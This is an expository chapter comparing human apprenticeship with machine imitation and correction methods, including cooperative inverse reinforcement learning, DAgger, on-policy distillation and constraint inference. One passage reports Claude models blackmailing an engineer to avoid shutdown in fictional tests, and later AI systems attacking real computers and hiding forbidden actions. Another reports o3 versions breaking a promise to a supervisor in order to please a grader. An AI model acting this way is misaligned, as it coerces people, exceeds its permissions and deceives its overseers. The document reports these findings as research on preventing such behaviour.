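A driving instructor may turn their head further than necessary to get a pupil to notice the mirrors. The methods in the previous section mostly assume that an expert is only trying to do the task well. But an expert who knows that a learner is watching can choose behaviour that rules out some reward functions that ordinary behaviour would not.

### A game with two phases

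*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) treats the demonstrator and the learner as two players on the same side. Both players, the "human" and the "robot", are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Neither player is rewarded for teaching or learning itself, so the human has a reason to teach only because a better-informed robot will later produce more of what the human wants.

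Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model apprenticeship learning as a version of this game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns, and the robot can learn from the human's actions. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. If the human ignores the robot and does whatever is best for the current turn, the robot's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But they prove that the human can sometimes do better with such a robot by choosing a different action.

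In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

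| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making two staples is the better choice for the human's own turn, but the robot will infer from it that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. A human who wasn't teaching would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot responds to that choice with 50 of each. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second.

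The same reasoning gives the full range of θ in which the human should make one of each. That choice leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips lead to 92θ. One of each is therefore at least as good as the alternatives when

92(1 − θ) ≤ 51 and 92θ ≤ 51

which means that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that knows the human may be teaching will interpret one of each differently, since θ could now be anywhere in this range. The average is still 0.5, though, so the robot still makes 50 of each.

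The average benefit in this example is small. If every θ is equally likely, teaching changes the human's choice in about 11% of cases and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3. The proof shows that expert behaviour isn't always the best lesson, but not how much better another lesson could be.

Unlike Thomas Hiat's secretive master, the human in this game also has a motive to teach, because everything the robot makes counts as the human's gain.

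Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a larger problem, in which a robot moved around a grid. A simulated human steered it for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. Each square's reward depended on its distance from several fixed points, and only the human knew each point's weight. The robot inferred the weights with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method.

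One kind of demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. The other, an "instructive" demonstrator, chose the path with the highest value of

reward − η × ‖expected features − features of this path‖²

The expected features are the average totals that the robot would associate with the true reward function, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match them. On one map, the ordinary demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive demonstrator visited both rewarding areas, and the robot's estimate of the whole map was much better.

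The comparison was repeated with 500 random sets of weights, using 3 features and then 10. Instructive demonstrations were better on all three measures: how much reward the robot missed by not knowing the true weights, how far its inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how far the behaviour predicted from the inferred rewards differed from the behaviour predicted from the true ones.

The robot missed the least reward when it expected the human to be somewhat imperfect. It could learn nothing from watching if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, the human could not signal which reward function was right, because many would lead to the same path.

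No people took part in this simulation, and the instructive demonstrator needed the exact weights to calculate its path. Anyone who had those weights could type them in instead. For apprenticeship learning, the result matters only if people who can't write down their reward function can still find an informative way to show it.

### Showing and doing

People do seem to manage this in simple tasks. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing it to someone else. (The paper dates from 2016, and its first author is Mark Ho, not the Ho of Ho and Ermon.) They began with a mathematical model of a teacher:

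P(teacher takes this path, given the reward) is proportional to P(observer infers the reward, given this path)^α

The observer in this formula assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest paths.

Suppose a room has two doors and someone is walking to the left one. They can turn left at once or walk ahead and turn later, and both routes are the same length. A person who just wants to reach that door takes each route 40% of the time and makes a mistake otherwise. A person who wants the right door ends up at the left one by mistake, 5% of the time by the early turn and 15% by the late turn. An observer with no prior opinion will be 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 89% sure that the person wants the left door after an early turn, but only 73% sure after a late one. With α at 1, a teacher is 1.2 times as likely to choose the early turn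 as the late one, and with α at 10, about seven times as likely.

Ho and colleagues tested the model with 60 people who moved around a grid with three possible goals. Everyone knew where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it, and the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that a teacher would approach from a particular side. Over three trials for each goal, people showing a partner approached from that side 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. The people showing a partner did this even though reaching the goal already revealed its location.

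In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, each of which could be safe or make them lose two points. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing the task went out of their way to walk on safe coloured tiles and sometimes looped between them. On average, they returned to a previously visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Walking on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

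Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching. Overall, it recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. This is encouraging for apprenticeship learning because it suggests that people can improve the data without any change to the algorithm.

However, the researchers had constrained the algorithm so that no coloured tile could be worth more than zero. Without that restriction, someone who walks round and round on orange tiles might seem to enjoy them. A driving instructor's exaggerated look in the mirror could be misread in the same way. A pupil who knows it is a lesson will discount the exaggeration, but an algorithm that treats the demonstration as ordinary driving may copy it.

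### Showing or telling

Teachers can also explain. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation with demonstration in an online game for pairs. The learner had eight seconds to steer around a screen and collect coloured shapes, some of which added a point while others took one away. The teacher could see what each shape was worth and, after each round, either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say what each of the eight kinds of shape was worth.

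An easy rule might make every blue shape good, while a harder one might make solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes good. Among the 208 pairs who finished, language worked better overall, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who only watched tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. If a teacher happened to collect mostly triangles, for example, the learner might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else bad.

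In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who taught by chat had to describe positions on the screen instead, and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier paper with almost the same title, also found demonstration more robust when teacher and learner perceive different things. Language is more precise but depends on the teacher and learner sharing concepts.

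Unlike the people in the tile experiment, most demonstrators in this game just played well. In the second experiment, 1,078 of their 1,430 demonstrations earned the maximum score. At intermediate difficulty, learners found the rule hard to learn even though their demonstrators found teaching easy. Intending to teach may therefore change a demonstration very little, leaving the learner to work out the rule.

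*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a similar pattern among artificial agents that developed their own ways of communicating. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. Language also held up better when the teacher was not very competent.

These results favour language partly because rules about coloured shapes are easy to put into words. Sumers and colleagues point out that people still teach music, dance, cooking and many trades by demonstration, even though those fields have large specialist vocabularies.

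### Learning to make stone tools

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, tested a physical skill by asking 184 adults to strike sharp flakes from flint, as early humans and their relatives began to do about 2.5 million years ago. A trained experimenter taught the first person in a chain, and each person had five minutes to learn before tutoring the next.

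One of the five groups saw only the tutor's finished flakes, and another watched the tutor work. In a third, called "basic teaching", the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a clearer view or adjust the learner's grip. The fourth group could also use gestures, and the fifth could use both gestures and speech. The estimates below are for the first learner in a chain.

| What the learner received | Total quality of flakes | Usable share of flakes | Chance of a usable flake per strike |
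|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestures as well | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| Speech as well | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

Watching was barely better than studying the finished flakes. The usable share rose most between watching and basic teaching, a step close to the difference between doing and showing. But basic teaching also included adjusting the learner's grip, which is a correction, so the increase can't all be credited to clearer demonstration. Speech helped most with total quality and the chance of success per strike. These estimates are rough. The plausible range for total quality was 11.1 to 21.4 after watching and 17.0 to 31.9 with speech.

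The benefits also faded, and by the fifth person in a chain all the groups performed at about the same level. Tutors further down the chain said less, and a smaller share of it was correct. They quickly lost the advice about the angle of the flint, while the advice about its edge lasted longer.

Morgan and colleagues gave learners five minutes to learn a skill that takes years to master. They accept that the groups might converge with enough practice, although they expect the differences to grow at first. Their experiment is good evidence that teaching speeds up the early stages of learning. It doesn't contradict Lave's claim that people can master a trade with little teaching, because the Monrovia tailors had years to practise.

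Other stone-tool experiments make the advantage of speech look less general. Morgan and colleagues describe two earlier ones that compared speech with symbolic gestures. One showed no difference, although it measured only whether each learner succeeded or failed. In the other, both groups made tools of similar shape and quality. The learners who heard an explanation copied the instructor's technique more closely, but they didn't yet have the skill to use it well.

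Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that learners taught by speech alone did worse than those taught by gesture alone or by both together. This is consistent with the table, because Morgan's tutors could use gestures as well as speech. But it suggests that speech is a poor substitute for showing when the skill is physical.

Some skills may not need a teacher. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that individuals could have worked out the techniques behind the earliest flaked tools themselves, so the tools are not clear evidence that people passed on know-how. If so, teaching may have sped up learning in Morgan's experiment without being necessary for it.

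### Examples and reasons

An explanation can also give the learner a reason, which may apply to situations that no example covers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has tested something like this. In fictional ethical dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training meant to prevent this.

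Their tests gave a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour after different kinds of training. A token is a word or a fragment of a word.

| Training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
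| The same kind of cases, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the first set of training examples, the model always avoided the unethical option in situations very like the test, but training on these examples had only a small effect. Training on answers that also explained the ethical considerations worked much better.

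The advice examples are the most interesting because they were less like the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma and the model advised them, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. Yet training on the advice examples matched the result of the largest set with about a twenty-eighth as much data. It also produced the best score for overall misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on cases like the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

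Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. They added fictional stories in which AI systems behaved well and the narration explained the characters' decisions. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

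They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice, as a final step, to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so advice alone was not enough and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

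The training method is also still behavioural cloning, so the model learns to reproduce a reason in the same way as the rest of the demonstration. A tailor's apprentice who hears why the master cuts the cloth wide can ask what to do with a different cloth, but a model in this kind of training cannot ask about its examples. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also found that models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own, so a model may learn to describe a set of values without fully adopting it.

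Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained Claude on cases like the test, and their successes came from particular data and a limited set of tests. But Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, so a near-perfect score on fictional dilemmas was probably a poor guide to how Claude would behave in real ones.

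## What does correcting the learner add?

A demonstration, however clear, covers only the situations the expert got into. A skilled driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording of skilled driving has few examples of steering back from the verge. A program that clones this driver will sooner or later steer slightly wrong and drift. It has few examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make a second mistake that takes it even further from anything in the recording, a problem researchers call compounding error.

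### From one mistake to a hundred

Suppose a task has T steps and each step can cost the learner at most 1. In the states the expert visits, the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. After one mistake the learner may be somewhere unfamiliar and get every remaining step wrong. Each of the T steps therefore has a chance ε of setting off up to T bad steps, which gives

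extra cost ≤ T × ε × T = εT²

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100. The total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the total error does grow this fast on some problems. The worst case is a learner that makes one mistake per run, always at the first step, and never recovers. If the chance of a mistake is instead 1% at every step, a learner that never recovers still spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps lost.

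Now suppose the policy has an error rate of 1% in the states it reaches by itself, including the bad ones. A run then contains about one mistake in total. If *u* is the most that a single mistake can cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, then

extra cost ≤ u × ε × T

With *u* equal to 1, the bound is 1 instead of 100. This smaller bound applies when the expert could quickly correct a mistake, such as drifting towards the verge. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, *u* may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two error rates are also measured in different states, and 1% may be harder to achieve in the states a clumsy learner gets into than in those a skilled driver visits.

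### DAgger

Training a policy on the states it reaches by itself requires someone to supply the right actions for those states. In Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the expert supplies them.

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy to copy the expert's actions.
2. The new policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the program records the states it reaches.
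3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains another policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, and finally keeps the policy that does best in a separate check.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, so that a very poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

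Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human as the expert. Training on more of the expert's laps did not improve cloning, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen.

In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies did get stuck in the early rounds, and the expert's answers there taught later policies to jump. These later policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

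The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read a word one letter at a time and used each guess to help with the next. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess affected only a small part of the input for the next letter, so errors were less likely to compound.

### Does the learner need the expert's help?

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the εT² penalty results partly from how researchers measured mistakes. The older analysis counts how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. Foster and colleagues instead use the logarithmic loss, log(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The sum of these losses over a recording measures how improbable the expert's whole run would be under the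 learner's policy. Developers already train language models with this loss.

Their proof considers an expert and a learner that start in the same place, where the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is choosing the actions, so a policy that rarely departs from the expert's recordings will also rarely stray from the expert's path when it acts alone.

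A learner with a 1% error rate at every step would still make at least one error in 63% of 100-step runs. But Foster and colleagues show that, when cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at any point in a run falls in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, at a rate that need not depend on the length of the task. For a 100-step task, this makes the guarantee roughly 100 times tighter than the older one for cloning. They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this guarantee in general without further assumptions about the policies the learner considers.

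In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the task. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complicated policy.

The theory assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The experiments ensured this by using a trained neural network as the expert and giving the learner the same kind of network. The learner in the racing game had to imitate a human driver using only a weighted sum of pixel colours, so the newer theory doesn't show that it could have managed without correction. The guarantee is also weaker when the expert acts unpredictably. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed again grows with T², and interaction doesn't prevent this.

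Foster and colleagues also construct cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but any error in it is easy to correct at the next step. In another, the expert indicates how bad each possible action would be, much as a master tailor might treat a crooked hem as minor and a narrow cut as serious. This information helps a learner that can interact with the expert, but makes no difference when added to the expert's recordings. In a third, the learner deliberately visits a state that the expert always avoids, because the expert's answer there reveals which policy the expert is following. Foster and colleagues call some of these examples contrived, but expect interaction to help in practice on particular problems.

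A learner can also recover from mistakes by practising without the expert. If Abbeel and Ng's car drifted onto the verge and stayed there, its position features would differ from the expert's. Their algorithm is therefore less prone to compounding error than cloning, although the expert never corrects the learner.

### Correction in language-model training

A language model continues from text it has already written, so an early mistake can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training examples. Developers now routinely train models on the models' own attempts. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developers typically follow fine-tuning on examples with one or more stages of training on preferences or rewards. A person who chooses between two of the model's answers is correcting the model, and so is a program that marks a mathematical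 answer wrong, but neither shows where in a long answer the mistake occurred.

On-policy distillation gives more detailed correction. The smaller "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model scores every token of it. The score compares the probabilities that the two models gave to that token after the same preceding text:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

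If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that word there. If the teacher gave it 60%, the score is +0.18. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, credits DAgger as an inspiration. It compares cloning to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It likens reinforcement learning to playing alone and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of the beginner's moves.

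Thinking Machines cites these results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. The second and third rows each show the result of adding a stage of training to a model that had already learned from a teacher's examples.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's examples only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
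| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Detailed correction produced better results than right-or-wrong marks in a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines got a similar result when it raised a model's mathematics score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that the same gain would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation if the model had imitated more examples instead. Detailed correction saves this computation only when there is a teacher that can already do the task. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that no teacher has yet, and distillation can then pass them on to other models with little computation.

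By 2026, on-policy distillation had become a core technique for the later stages of training, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The paper finds that the teacher and student need compatible patterns of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already met in training, so a higher test score is not enough. Researchers are also using the method earlier in training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages from its training text for up to 512 tokens, and a teacher scores these continuations as well.

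It is therefore fair to say that Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm involves no correction, but this isn't true of machine learning as a whole. LEAP was already learning from engineers' overrides in 1985.

### How does this compare with a master's correction?

A master can give an apprentice the reason for a correction, while on-policy distillation gives the student only numbers. *OPMD* (2026) notes that on-policy distillation passes on what the teacher predicts but not the computation behind it. The paper's own method also trains the student on internal states derived from the teacher's, and it had the highest average accuracy of the distillation methods tested. But internal states are not reasons that a student could question or apply to a different problem.

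Some methods do use written comments. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which one copy of a model sees feedback on an attempt and then scores the attempt again. The other copy, which doesn't see the feedback, learns from those scores. If the feedback explains what was wrong, the explanation can affect training, as the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's examples did.

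A master can also judge the whole piece. A tailor who sees that a jacket hangs badly may trace the fault to a cut made days earlier. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The right answer was zero, because the ice melts. The teacher model gave low scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning scores the final answer but doesn't identify which step caused the failure. Thinking Machines suggests combining the two signals in future research.

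A Yucatec midwife's mentor sees her work develop over years. The teacher model in ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't change, and its probabilities depend only on the text it is given, so it would score a repeated mistake the same way every time. A master might notice the repetition and try another explanation, or give the apprentice an easier task.

### Remembering past corrections

DAgger keeps every correction, because each new policy trains on all the data collected so far. Language models can lose what they learned earlier when developers train them on something new. Thinking Machines measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model it wanted to use as a company assistant. The model first scored 18% on questions about the company's internal documents and 85% on a test of following instructions. Training on the documents raised the document score to 43% but cut the instruction-following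 score to 45%.

Mixing ordinary conversations into the training reduced the damage, giving scores of 36% and 79%. Thinking Machines then used the original model as a teacher to correct the new one, which raised the scores to 41% and 83%. The model recovered most of its old behaviour and kept the new knowledge, but this took a separate stage of training.

Researchers in continual learning try to let systems keep learning without this kind of loss. Hou and colleagues describe studies in which training on a series of new tasks weakened both instruction following and safety training. Some of the apparent loss is knowledge that the model still has but no longer applies to the task. Training a model on its own attempts also tends to cause less forgetting than training it on somebody else's examples, which is another advantage of correction over demonstration.

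Much of the recent work leaves the model unchanged. Hou and colleagues describe systems that store notes, reusable skills and rules of behaviour outside the model and consult them in later sessions. A user's correction can last between sessions, as it might in an apprentice's notebook, if the system finds the right note and applies it. Other researchers want the model itself to learn after release. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that trains a model on feedback from its use and stores past experiences so that the model can learn from them again.

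These methods do not yet let systems learn reliably on the job. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each field shared a hidden pattern, such as the layout of a body of code or the habits of an opponent, which a system could discover only by remembering earlier tasks. They measured how much each model improved through experience, separately from its initial ability. Some of the systems they tested had dedicated memories, but they still concluded that the field needs better continual learning systems.

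### Learning to please the corrector

Correction also adds a risk, absent from watching, that the learner will aim for the corrector's approval instead of good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. In a coding test, each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty.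 For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Human apprentices can also learn to please a master, but a tailor's apprentice has to satisfy customers and other tailors too, who may not share the master's blind spots.

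## What do community and membership add?

A tailor's apprentice learns from other tailors as well as from the master. They decide whose work is worth copying, object when somebody breaks a rule of the trade, and argue about the rules. In time they may accept the apprentice as one of them. A recording of one tailor at work contains none of this, although a machine might get some of it from other sources.

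### Who counts as an expert?

Practitioners of a trade can change their minds about who is an expert, but apprenticeship learning has no such check on whoever supplied the recordings, as the example of the "nasty" driver shows.

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simulated shop. A shopper can pay $30 for a trinket worth $60 to them, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100 if caught. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30, and stealing is worth 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 30%. Under these conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learning program will learn to steal, and so will a second program that infers a reward function from the first one's behaviour. Nothing in the recorded behaviour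 shows that this shopper is a bad example, but anyone else in the shop could have pointed it out.

Developers can partly make up for this by choosing whose judgement to use. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), when developers train language models on human ratings, the raters often act more like a jury than like voters. The developer writes the criteria, and the raters apply them on its behalf. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that judgements about harm might come from the people most exposed to it, partly because they tend to know more about it.

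The choice of judges can matter a great deal. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which posts by drag queens often got high toxicity scores because they contained words that are insulting elsewhere. The words were playful within that community, and raters from it would probably have recognised this. But practitioners of a trade can also dispute who the experts are, while raters can do so only if the developer gives them a way.

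### Forbidden or just useless?

Competent people rarely break the norms of their trade, so recordings of their work contain few breaches. Suppose customers bring their own cloth to a tailor's shop, and the shop has a rule that leftover cloth goes back to the customer. The tailor lines every pocket with cotton that costs the shop $2, although free offcuts are available. The tailor also never sews with fishing line. A recording would show the tailor using neither the offcuts nor fishing line, but it wouldn't show that using the offcuts is forbidden while fishing line is just a bad way to sew.

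A program that matches the tailor's feature expectations will avoid both, which causes no trouble while the shop stays the same. But if the cotton runs out, the offcuts become the obvious substitute, and the program has learned no reason not to use them.

Inverse constraint learning methods infer what an expert treats as off limits. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for behaviour that would have earned the expert more reward but that the expert avoided. They assume that the program is given the reward for the task. If that reward includes saving the shop money, the $2 the tailor keeps spending is evidence of a prohibition. Using fishing line would not save money, so the tailor's avoidance of it is not evidence of one.

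Their program alternates between two steps. It finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint, then chooses a new constraint that penalises this policy as heavily as possible compared with the expert. With only one task, this can forbid everything the expert didn't do, even something the expert avoided for another reason, perhaps because the offcuts were the wrong colour that day. Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint. An action that is useless in one task may be one the expert takes in another, which shows that it is allowed.

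They also work out when recordings would identify the true constraint. The program needs as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of a state and an action, among other strong conditions. A small world with 100 states and five actions would require 500 policies.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, get variety from different people instead of different tasks. On a small grid, one simulated walker liked grass and another liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program received ten paths from each, shuffled together. It sorted the paths into two groups, estimated what each group liked, and then considered forbidding squares that neither walker had visited. Forbidding a square rules out every path through it, so the recorded paths get a larger share of the probability. The program kept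 a prohibition if it increased that share enough.

Over 50 repetitions, the program found an average of about 96% of the forbidden squares, and about 87% of the squares it forbade were in fact forbidden. The mistakes were squares that neither walker had a reason to visit, the same problem as with the fishing line. Separating the two walkers' tastes improved the constraints only slightly, since the figures were about 94% and 86% when the program treated all the paths as one walker's.

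Water in this grid was impassable, so it was more like a wall than a norm, which people can break. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot represent a rule that experts sometimes break, such as a speed limit. The two walkers also never met. Variety among demonstrators can rule out some false prohibitions, but if every tailor on a street avoided a good technique because of the same mistaken belief, the program would infer that the technique was forbidden.

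*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) takes a more cautious approach. Its method is guaranteed to forbid only what is off limits, but it may miss other prohibitions.

Even when the inferred constraint fits perfectly, it may not be the rule the expert followed. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the situations in which failure has become inevitable, a larger set than the failures themselves. Suppose a driver's rule is not to hit trees, and there is no room to steer around one. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. A safe driver going that fast is never less than 25 metres from the tree, so the inferred constraint forbids being any closer at that speed.

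A lorry with brakes half as strong needs 50 metres to stop. Under the constraint learned from the car, the lorry could be 30 metres from the tree without breaking any rule and still be certain to hit it. A new lorry driver who knows that the rule is about avoiding trees can work out the longer distance.

Some earlier methods needed examples of unsafe behaviour, or risky trial and error, to find the limits. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only recordings of safe behaviour. Its program learns the effects of actions in situations close to the expert's path, then generates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward. It treats these as probably forbidden because the expert didn't take them. In simulated robot control, this method produced safer behaviour from less data than existing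 methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It still assumes that the expert's behaviour is nearly the best the rules allow, so a tailor who hadn't noticed a way to save money would appear to be obeying a rule against it.

### Can a reward function represent a norm?

Arnold and colleagues responded to the proposal that machines could learn ethical behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. They argue that people judge an action by what happened and also by what the agent intended, what reasons it had, which norms applied and what it would have done in other circumstances. Calling a nurse for a person in pain and holding the person's hand are different actions, but both may follow the same norm. A program that has only learned what people do cannot explain its own actions in these terms, which makes it harder for others to correct.

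They also point out that norms save people from having to try everything. Nobody should need to experience a stabbing, or even watch one, to learn not to stab people. A program that learns from observed behaviour cannot choose which situations it sees, and in a well-behaved community it will see very few forbidden acts.

Their technical objection concerns norms that depend on the past. For example, an apprentice might carry clothes between a cutting table, an iron and a fitting room. New clothes go from the table to the iron and then to the fitting room, while clothes that need altering go the other way. The right next step at the iron therefore depends on where the clothes came from.

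Suppose the program's state records only that the apprentice is at the iron. Any reward function based on such states and the actions taken in them has a best policy that always makes the same choice at the iron, and so breaks one of the two rules. Arnold and colleagues prove this with an abstract example of the same structure. The designer could add the previous location to the state, but would first have to know that it matters. Recording the entire past would make every state unique, so nothing learned in one would apply to another.

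This objection is weaker against language models, because their state is all of the text so far. A model can in principle learn which earlier details matter, but it still needs examples that show which ones do.

Arnold and colleagues recommend storing norms as explicit logical rules, which people can read, argue about and change, and letting reinforcement learning maximise reward within them. Two of the three researchers, Kasenberg and Scheutz, developed a method for inferring such rules from behaviour, to show that machines could also learn them. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) uses a logic with terms for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", which can express the rule about the iron directly. The program searches for short formulas that the demonstrator's behaviour obeys much better than random behaviour would. It measures a breach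 by counting the moments it would have to ignore for the rest of the behaviour to obey the formula, giving later moments less weight.

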